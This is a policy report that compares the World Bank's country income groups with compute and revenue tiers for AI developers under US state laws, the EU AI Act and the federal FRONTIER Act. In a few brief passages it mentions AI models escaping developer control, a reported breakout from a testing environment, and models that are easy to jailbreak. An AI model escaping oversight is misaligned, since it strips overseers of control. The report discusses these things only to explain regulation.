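# Country Income Groups as a Model for Tiering AI Developers by Compute or Revenue

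## Country income groups and AI developer tiers

Each year, the World Bank sorts the world's economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups using a single figure, national income per resident. Legislators in the United States have begun to sort artificial intelligence (AI) developers in a comparable way. Their laws and bills classify companies by the computation used for their models, their revenue or their spending on development, and place more safety duties on companies with larger figures. In this report, a tier is a class of developers with its own set of duties, an indicator is the quantity used for sorting, and a cutoff is the value at which a country or developer changes class.

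Designers of either kind of scheme must decide what to measure, where to set the thresholds, how often to change them and how to treat a country or company close to one. The World Bank has made these decisions publicly since 1989, so its record is evidence of how they turn out. A search found no earlier comparison between country income groups and AI developer tiers, so the comparison is this report's own.

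### The four income groups

Gross national income (GNI) is the income that a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad. The World Bank classifies countries by GNI per capita, which is GNI divided by population. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures production inside a country's borders, whoever owns it. Profit that a foreign-owned mine sends abroad counts towards GDP but not GNI, while a resident's dividends from foreign shares count towards GNI but not GDP. The Bank prefers GNI because it represents national income rather than the value of domestic production, according to its *Why use GNI per capita to classify economies into income groupings?* It converts each country's figure into US dollars with the Atlas method, which uses an inflation-adjusted three-year average exchange rate.

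GNI per capita does not measure what a typical resident takes home, as the World Bank warned when Jordan changed group in July 2026, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan reclassified as upper-middle-income economy by World Bank* (2026). Companies and governments receive part of national income, and an average does not show how residents share the rest. The figure can also be too low in poorer countries, where much work is informal or for subsistence and is left out of the national accounts.

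The cutoffs below apply from July 2026 to June 2027 and follow the World Bank's definition, as given in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The last column lists the economies that changed group this year, according to the Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

| Income group | GNI per capita in 2025 | Economies that entered in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | None |
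| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Togo |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Jordan, Micronesia, Philippines, Sri Lanka, Viet Nam |
| High | More than $14,375 | None |

A hypothetical country with a GNI of $50 billion and 10 million residents has a GNI per capita of $5,000, which puts it in the upper-middle group. If a new census finds 11 million residents, the figure drops to about $4,550 and the country belongs in the lower-middle group, even though its economy has not shrunk.

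Every July 1 the World Bank assigns each economy to a group based on its income estimate for the previous calendar year. The assignment stands for twelve months, even if statisticians revise the estimate. The current list covers 218 economies. The Bank can temporarily leave out a country when recent data are missing, as it did with Venezuela from 2021 to 2024 and Ethiopia in 2024.

The cutoffs are absolute. A country's group depends on its own income, not its rank, so any number of countries can be rich. The cutoffs also don't mark natural gaps in the distribution of incomes, a limitation that Bertha Rohenkohl and Pablo Arriagada discuss in Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* People's lives need not change noticeably when their country moves from just below a cutoff to just above it. Viet Nam spent the year to June 2026 in the lower-middle group with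 a GNI per capita of $4,490, $5 below the cutoff, according to the World Bank's *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2026). That is the smallest possible gap, because the Bank rounds incomes to end in zero and cutoffs to end in five so that no country lands exactly on a cutoff.

### History and uses of the classification

*The World Bank's Classification of Countries by Income* (Fantom and Serajuddin, 2016) traces the idea behind the present income groups to a 1965 essay on the Bank's future that divided countries into very poor, poor, middle income and rich. The Bank presented its own method in 1978 in the first *World Development Report*, its flagship annual study.

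Those early lists used different criteria for different countries. According to the World Bank's *How are the income group thresholds updated?*, the Bank split "developing economies" into low and middle income, but defined "industrial" countries by their membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states. Oil exporters with surplus capital and centrally planned economies had separate headings. Since 1989, the Bank has classified every economy by GNI per capita. It took the lower cutoffs largely from existing lending rules, set the high-income cutoff so that all the countries it had called industrial landed in the top group, and has since adjusted the cutoffs for inflation.

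Because the income thresholds are fixed in real terms, economic growth has shrunk the low-income group and enlarged the high-income one. The list for fiscal year 1989, based on 1987 incomes, had 163 economies: 49 low, 46 lower-middle, 27 upper-middle and 41 high. By fiscal year 2016, Fantom and Serajuddin counted 31 low, 51 lower-middle, 53 upper-middle and 80 high. The low-income share of economies has fallen from 30% in 1987 to 11% in the latest list. The high-income share rose from 25% to 40% between 1987 and 2024, according to the World Bank's *Understanding country income* (2025). The change is larger by population, since more than half of humanity lived in low-income countries in 1987 and less than a tenth does now.

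The Bank built the classification for analytical tables and charts that compare groups of similar countries. The classification does not by itself decide who may borrow from the Bank, though many people assume it does. The Bank's lending rules have their own cutoffs, and eligibility also depends on a country's creditworthiness. Fantom and Serajuddin report that in fiscal year 2016, only 30 of the 77 countries that could borrow from the International Development Association, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, were low-income.

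Fantom and Serajuddin report that aid agencies use the income groups to allocate money and that European and US authorities have used them to decide which countries get preferential access to their markets. Since fiscal year 2019, the World Bank itself has added a surcharge to some loans for countries that stay above the high-income cutoff for more than two consecutive years, although it states on its help pages that the groups have no operational implications for the Bank.

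### Training compute and frontier developers

Today's widely used AI models contain a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how they turn inputs into outputs. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The similar terms FLOPS and FLOP/s measure speed, in floating-point operations per second.

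The most important compute threshold in American AI rules is 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each running nonstop at 10^15 operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a foundation model as one that a developer has trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The model behind a general-purpose chatbot qualifies, but a program that only reads chest X-rays does not. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer.

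Rules of this kind typically start with compute and then use money to identify the larger companies. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes California as the first US state to regulate frontier developers directly. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, California uses the 10^26 compute threshold and treats a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, would combine revenue with spending on AI development. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee. Scott Franklin, a congressman who supports the bill, justified having tiers in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way."

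Compute, revenue and spending are totals, so a company moves towards the next tier just by growing. The World Bank instead divides GNI by population and applies the same cutoffs to a country of a billion people and an island of 40,000, so a country's size alone does not push it up. Compute is also measured for each model, while revenue is measured for the whole company. A single training run can therefore make a firm a frontier developer, and its revenue then determines its tier.

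### How the two cases differ

Income is close to what the Bank wants to describe, since the groups are income groups and a country with GNI per capita above $14,375 is high-income by definition. The Bank goes beyond what income shows when it presents the groups as a picture of development, and it concedes that GNI per capita does not directly measure development or the welfare of residents. It defends the figure as easy to obtain and often closely correlated with life expectancy, child mortality and school enrolment. This defence is fairly good, because anyone can check it against those statistics.

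Compute and revenue serve as proxies for risk in the regulation of AI developers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The FRONTIER Act is more explicit, and would require the official in charge to set each cutoff at the level that best includes developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the others. The bill defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon, by acting without human oversight in ways that amount to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

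Neither a count of operations nor a revenue figure measures any of this, though either may still be a serviceable guide. Comparing the two cases suggests that such a guide is much harder to test than income. The World Bank can compare income with decades of mortality data for about two hundred countries. A regulator of frontier developers has only a handful of companies to observe, and is trying to prevent the events that would show whether the cutoff was in the right place.

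The Bank's groups have also served as a proxy for where the world's poor live. Fantom and Serajuddin recount earlier research estimating that 94% of extremely poor people lived in low-income countries in 1990, but that by 2008 about 74% lived in middle-income countries. Large countries had moved into the middle-income group while many of their people remained poor. The groups still measured average income accurately, but a donor who used the low-income list to find the world's poor would by then have missed about three quarters of them. A compute cutoff could similarly stop tracking risk, even if everyone counted operations correctly.

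The other main difference is that a low income group can bring a country cheaper loans, more aid and easier terms of trade, while a high tier brings a developer more duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and each higher tier would also carry the duties of every tier below it. Both countries and developers can therefore gain from staying below a threshold, because a country keeps its benefits and a developer avoids new duties.

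Countries seem to have more reason to move up a group than AI developers have to move up a tier. Fantom and Serajuddin note that some governments have made reaching the next income group an official target. The Manila Bulletin's *Philippines stuck in lower-middle income group as World Bank raises threshold* (2024) described the country as languishing in its group, while pointing out that moving up would end its access to low interest rates on development aid. The Philippines moved up two years later. A higher developer tier has no obvious appeal of that sort, although a company might conceivably advertise its audits.

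Governments also have less control over the figure used to classify them than companies do. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because results from its 2022 census cut its estimated population by 11.7%. A developer decides how large a training run will be before starting it, so it can plan a run just under 10^26 operations if the duties above that threshold look expensive.

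## Deciding what the tiers are for and which duties they carry

The World Bank's income groups classify countries, and separate lending rules determine what the Bank does for them. Tiers of AI developers both classify companies and set their duties, because the law that defines a "large frontier developer" also lists what such a company must do. A designer should therefore decide what a tier is for before choosing its cutoff, since a cutoff that suits one duty may be too high or too low for another.

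### The World Bank's separate lending rules

The Bank calculates GNI per capita the same way for both systems but uses different cutoffs. In fiscal year 2016, the low-income group ended at $1,045, while the income guideline for the International Development Association (IDA) was $1,215. A country with a GNI per capita of $1,100 was therefore middle-income in the Bank's statistics but below the guideline for its cheapest loans.

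This gap explains only some of the 47 middle-income countries that could borrow from IDA that year. Nine were in the upper-middle group, with incomes more than three times the guideline. Fantom and Serajuddin explain that creditworthiness, or how safely a country can take on ordinary debt, matters more than income. Thirteen high-income countries could still borrow from the Bank's other main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD). The Bank considers a country's institutions and credit rating, as well as its income, before ending that access.

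The lending rules therefore combine a measure of need with a measure of ability to repay. The income groups use only income, and their two lower cutoffs come from lending rules with narrow purposes. One rule let countries favour their own contractors when awarding construction work, and the other concerned 17-year repayment terms, which the Bank no longer offers.

Outsiders nevertheless used the groups to decide which countries get financial benefits. As of 2016, the OECD used the high-income cutoff to help decide which countries could receive official development aid. Its export credit rules used the upper limit of the lower-middle-income group as the cutoff for tied aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor's goods. The US Trade Act of 1974 requires the president to remove high-income countries from a reduced-tariff program. Fantom and Serajuddin also list the European Commission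 and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria among the bodies that have used the groups to allocate resources. Some drug companies have used the groups to decide which countries get lower prices for medicines.

One set of cutoffs cannot suit all these users. In 2012, 47% of people in low-income countries lived in extreme poverty, compared with 19% in lower-middle-income countries, so the low-income list suits a donor looking for places where poverty is most common. But those countries held only 30% of the world's extremely poor people, so a donor trying to reach as many of them as possible would miss most of them by using that list. Fantom and Serajuddin found that people disagreed widely about where the cutoffs should be, depending largely on what they wanted the groups for.

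Outsiders could start using AI tiers in the same way. An insurer, a procurement office or another government could adopt the label "large frontier developer" for a purpose lawmakers never considered. A statute can reduce this risk by stating what each tier represents and why it carries each of its duties.

### Hazard and capacity

An AI tier can mark hazard (how much harm a developer's models could do), capacity (how well the developer can bear the cost of a duty), or both. The two often rise together because the largest models are expensive to train, but a developer can rank high on one and low on the other. A young company could spend its investors' money on a very capable model before it has many customers. A supermarket chain could have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and use AI only to forecast demand.

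American rules mostly use compute as a sign of hazard and money as a sign of capacity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses both. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), the act aims to reach the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks, while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems.

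New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used compute to define its upper tier of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. Under the earlier definition, two companies that trained equally large models would have been in the same tier. They can now have quite different duties if one earns much less than the other.

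The FRONTIER Act leaves unresolved whether its tiers should reflect hazard or capacity. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set both compute and revenue cutoffs by catastrophic risk, which is a pure hazard criterion. But in the press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin defended the tiers partly on capacity grounds, saying that they would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The bill does tell the Under Secretary to consider how a new cutoff would affect the companies it covers, but an official who applied the hazard criterion strictly might still struggle to justify any revenue cutoff, because having few paying customers does not make a model safer.

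Some duties are also meant to teach the government about the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risk, and public bodies check what they disclose. This purpose favours wide coverage for disclosures that are easy to make, since a government that hears only from the biggest companies will learn little about the rest. The report treats which companies to cover as a choice that California still faces as it implements the law.

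### Which duties follow from hazard and which from capacity

Hazard alone justifies requiring developers to report incidents. If a model escapes its developer's control, the authorities need to know however small the company is, and a report costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act would set the same deadlines for the same broad group.

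California allows 15 days for reporting. Singer and Phillips-Robins say California's duty applies only to large developers, but the only difference Morrison Foerster mentions between the two states' reporting rules is the deadline.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In New York, unauthorized access to a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has no such condition. The theft of a frontier model's weights would trigger a report under the federal bill even if the thief had not yet used them, but not under that part of New York's law. The federal definition fits the purpose better because a regulator can do more about a stolen model before anyone has used it to hurt people.

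New York requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its section on civil penalties lets the attorney general seek them only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Singer and Phillips-Robins likewise describe California's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, as applying to large developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the government seek up to $1 million per violation per day from any frontier developer, which is more consistent with treating incident reports as a matter of hazard.

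Requiring companies to pay for outside audits makes sense only where there is both hazard and the capacity to pay. There is little point in auditing a company whose models could do no serious harm. Among companies whose models could do serious harm, the cost is hardest on the small ones, because much of an auditor's work is the same whatever the client's size. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 4% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $50 million, but only 0.04% if it is $5 billion.

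The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside review, with different standards:

- A large frontier developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.
- A very large frontier developer would also hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would report at least every six months.

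A company could pass the yearly audit by faithfully following a weak framework, and only companies in the very large tier would have to show an outsider that their frameworks were strong. Verifiers would need broad access and considerable expertise, so limited capacity is a reason to exempt smaller companies. But hazard alone gives no clear reason why the adequacy of a company's safeguards should matter only once it has spent $10 billion.

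Fees should depend mainly on a developer's capacity to pay. New York divides the running costs of its oversight office among large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would charge them enough to fund the federal register of such companies. These fees don't directly make models safer, so there is no reason to charge a small company merely because its model is powerful.

The hardest case is a developer with high hazard and low capacity. A legislature could pay for its audit, have government staff test its models or accept a lighter review. It could also decide that a company unable to afford basic checks shouldn't train such a model, much as regulators don't excuse a small chemical plant from safety rules. As a backstop, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever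 its developer's revenue, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. That power would help only if the government learned of the danger in time, which is another reason to make even the smallest frontier developers report incidents.

### The laws and the federal bill compared

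In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey describes all three state laws as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) regard the similarities between the New York and California laws as more important than their differences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

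The states differ most on outside audits. Illinois requires them every year under SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. No other US jurisdiction had such a requirement at that point, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's legislature also dropped an audit requirement before passing SB 53.

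The table compares the main tests and duties. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The compute cutoffs for Illinois and the European Union (EU) come from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The other EU entries describe the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
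|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
| Money test for further duties | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Same as California | Has a separate class of large developers | None | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
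| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 | Must assess and reduce risks | Large and very large developers |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required | Without undue delay | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | No yearly audit | Yearly for large and very large developers, plus ongoing verification for very large ones |
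| Registration | None | Every two years | State disclosure, from 2027 | Must notify the European Commission | Yearly |
| Status | In force | Enforceable from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025 | Bill in Congress |

The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, a category much like the American "foundation model". All of these developers must meet some basic requirements, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. The Act has no revenue test for these extra duties, so it bases them more on hazard than the American laws do. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has the extra duties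 in Europe, but the model falls below the threshold in all three states and the federal bill.

The American revenue and spending tests also pick out different companies. Consider two hypothetical frontier developers. An established software company that earns $1 billion a year and has spent $600 million on AI over three years would be large in California and New York but in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and has spent $4 billion on AI over the same period would be large under the FRONTIER Act but below the revenue cutoff in both states. The states' revenue test looks more like a measure of capacity, while the federal spending test is probably closer to a measure of hazard, since AI development spending is more likely than general revenue to go into powerful models.

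These differences would matter less if the FRONTIER Act were enacted. Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for frontier transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and the office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. General laws, laws protecting children and rules on how businesses use AI would still apply.

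The legislative record from early September lists no action on the bill since the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A search found no news of further action after the November elections. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors may have to introduce it again.

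State laws are therefore the ones American developers must plan for. Crowell & Moring report that one company has already released a voluntary governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements.

### Cliffs and phased duties

A cliff arises when many duties start at the same figure. In New York, a frontier developer with revenue of $499 million must publish a basic transparency report for each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If its revenue rises to $501 million, it must also do the following from the next year:

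- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year
- add summaries of its risk assessments to its transparency reports
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight office's costs.

It also becomes liable to the civil penalties described above. Nothing about the company's models need have changed.

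The size of the jump in duties affects what a company near the line will do. Suppose the additional duties cost $10 million a year and all begin at $500 million in revenue. If a company just below that line signed a contract that brought in $5 million in profit and pushed it over, it would be $5 million worse off that year. If duties costing $4 million began at $500 million and the rest began at $2 billion, the same contract would leave the company $1 million better off. A company past both lines would pay the full $10 million under either design.

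The FRONTIER Act would divide its duties among three thresholds. Developers that pass 10^26 operations would have to produce transparency reports and report incidents. The large tier would add the framework, a yearly audit, registration, a fee and regular reports on internal use, and the very large tier would add ongoing verification. This is more gradual than the state laws, though a developer entering the large tier would still take on five duties at once.

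The World Bank's lending system also has an intermediate step. In fiscal year 2016, 18 countries had "blend" status, which let them take IBRD loans on harder terms while they could still borrow from IDA. Outside users of the income groups have created something similar without coordinating, since tied aid stops at one cutoff and the US tariff preferences stop at a higher one. But the high-income cutoff is still somewhat abrupt, because a country that passes it can lose both development aid and those preferences.

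Phasing has drawbacks. Each additional cutoff creates another group of companies close to it and another calculation for the regulator to check. Franklin described the bill's targets as a "handful of companies", and three tiers might split them into groups of one or two. At that point the government is nearly writing rules for individual firms, and each firm has a strong reason to lobby over its own cutoff. Some duties also depend on others. An auditor can't check whether a company has followed its framework until the company has written one, so the audit duty must start at the same cutoff as the framework duty or a higher one.

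Phasing in duties by size also helps less when companies grow quickly, because a developer could cross two thresholds within a year. Phasing them in by time can give such a developer longer to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer at least 90 days after it first qualified as large to publish its framework and arrange its audit. Illinois staggers its duties by calendar date, with disclosure and whistleblower protections starting in 2027 and frameworks and audits in 2028. That gives today's companies time to prepare, but it won't help one that first becomes large in 2030.

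A single threshold would make sense if danger rose sharply there, or if the duties it triggered were cheap. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting the second condition. Nothing suggests that catastrophic risk jumps when a company's revenue passes $500 million, so the case for starting the costly duties together there rests on simplicity. That is a reasonable argument for a state with a small oversight office, but gradual steps seem better for a federal regulator with more staff, provided that the cheap, hazard-based duties all begin at the lowest threshold.

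### Regulating the company or the model

A designer must also decide whether the model or the company should trigger the rules. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act use a model to decide whether a company is covered, then place most of the costly duties on the company as a whole.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan also proposed deciding which developers to regulate by features of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development, rather than by the compute used for a particular model. They considered training compute an increasingly poor guide, partly because developers had learned to improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when answering.

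They argued more broadly that many of the risks come from how a company behaves. A developer has to protect its weights and research from theft, control how its own staff use unreleased models, and decide when a model is ready for the public. It makes these decisions across many models, including some it will never sell. Bank supervision follows similar reasoning, because an examiner who looked only at individual loans could miss a badly run bank.

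Later events have strengthened this part of the case. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Rules that applied only after a model's release would have come too late for such an incident. New York and California both require large developers to address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would extend independent verification to internal use.

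The main objection is that a company test can miss a dangerous model from a small company. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the 10^26 threshold would not have covered the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in October 2025. US government testing had found those models far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. They raised this as a weakness of compute thresholds, but spending thresholds share it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model cheaply, both its compute and its budget may stay below the thresholds.

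A company test used alone could also cover too many companies. A bank or carmaker may spend heavily on AI without developing anything that could help someone make a weapon. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of the frontier burdens relatively benign models with unnecessary rules. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by combining the tests. The FRONTIER Act, for example, applies its spending cutoffs only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

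Supervising a company also has less effect once it publishes a model's weights. Other people can then run and alter the model on their own computers, and an audit of the developer's internal controls doesn't cover what they do. The developer's decision to publish can still be scrutinized, but anyone who uses the model afterwards needs information about that specific model, which is a good reason to keep transparency reports tied to individual models.

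In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) questions how much either approach can achieve. Howell argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that frontier developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. A hospital, for example, decides which patients a system will affect and who checks its advice, and the developer may know neither. This is a strong argument for rules in each sector, but rules on developers are still needed, because hospital regulators would have no power over a model that escaped during testing at the company that built it.

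These objections apply mainly to the trigger for entering a tier. They give little reason to stop making the company responsible for frameworks, audits and controls on internal use, since only the company can carry them out. A legislature could place a developer in the lowest tier if it either trained one very large model or spent a great deal on general-purpose AI development. That would cover a heavy spender that kept each model just under 10^26 operations, though it would still miss a small company with a cheap and dangerous model.

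## Measuring developers by training compute

Using training compute to decide which companies are frontier developers makes sense only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. The World Bank's researchers tested a similar assumption about their own indicator by checking whether countries with higher incomes also do better on separately measured outcomes.

### The Bank's test for income

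Fantom and Serajuddin used Spearman's rank correlation to compare GNI per capita with four outcomes. This method ranks countries by income and again by the outcome, then measures how closely the two rankings match. A result of 1 means they match exactly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way.

| Outcome, averaged over 2006 to 2010 | Rank correlation with GNI per capita | Economies compared |
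|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment | 0.78 | 132 |
| Births attended by skilled health staff | 0.80 | 147 |
| Underweight children under five | −0.70 | 98 |
| People living on less than $2 a day | −0.88 | 120 |

These relationships are strong and barely depend on how the Bank converts currencies. When Fantom and Serajuddin adjusted for local prices instead of using exchange rates, no figure changed by more than 0.02. They also note that most countries have new income and population data every year, but new poverty data much less often. Income is therefore a useful stand-in for outcomes that are harder to observe.

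Even when two measures are highly correlated, a cutoff can put some cases in the wrong group. Suppose five countries rank in the same order on income and schooling, except that the two richest swap places on schooling, as do the two poorest. The rank correlation is 0.80, the same as the Bank's result for attended births. But an income cutoff between the two richest countries would put the country that ranks first in schooling in the lower group.

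### Why AI has no equivalent test

To repeat the Bank's test for AI, a regulator would need a record of the harm each model had caused, but catastrophes are too rare to rank models by. Incident reports under the new laws may eventually provide a partial record, though a company could report more incidents only because it had more users or looked harder for problems.

Two unrelated rankings of five developers would correlate at 0.80 or higher by chance about one time in fifteen. Chance could not plausibly produce such a correlation across the Bank's 147 economies.

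Researchers use capability, usually measured by scores on standard tests called benchmarks, as a stand-in for risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) connect training compute to risk in three steps. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

Each link is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. If every link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in each were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the last link. Heim and Koessler say that risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can cope with an attack. More capable models may be safer in some respects,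 for instance if they make fewer errors or are harder to trick. Heim and Koessler found no data that would settle whether these safety gains outweigh the added risks.

The first two links are easier to check. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, fitted curves relating compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute it knew. It then hid each model's compute in turn and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close given that training runs differ in compute by factors of thousands.

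But an error of that size matters near a cutoff. Epoch AI's method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Epoch AI also estimates the compute of several leading models from benchmark scores, because their developers don't disclose enough. Those models can't count as further evidence that compute predicts capability, because the estimates are based on that assumption.

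### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available way to decide which models deserved a closer look. Their most practical argument is that developers can estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, because such runs are expensive and developers plan them carefully. A capability test has to wait until there is a model to test, but a rule based on compute can require good security during training, when a thief could already steal the model.

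Compute is also a single number that a developer can calculate easily. Companies that rent out computing power can check how much a customer has used without seeing the model or its training data. The measure is hard to evade because training the same model with less compute generally makes it less capable, whereas a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful.

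Finally, training compute gives some indication of a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the smaller run higher, at tens of millions of dollars. By either estimate, most universities and start-ups could not afford to train such models.

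That protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028.

Compute can be harder for outsiders to check than this case suggests. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's figure is more credible because it comes from an analysis of individual models and their hardware, but the disagreement shows why a regulator needs developers' own records.

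### Reaching the same capability with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. With better data, a model can learn as much from less text. Better designs also help. For example, many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only some of the model's parameters, or weights. The compute needed for training depends mainly on these active parameters.

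Two DeepSeek models show how large the savings can be. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from later that year with 8 or 16 billion active parameters, whose base version performs as well as V4-Pro's. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data for this. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the newer one would have needed between a sixth and a third of the compute.

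One pair of models doesn't establish an annual rate of efficiency gains, but even a moderate rate would soon let dangerous models fall below a fixed cutoff. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous capability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The first model would reach the American threshold, but an equally capable model three years later would be below even the European one.

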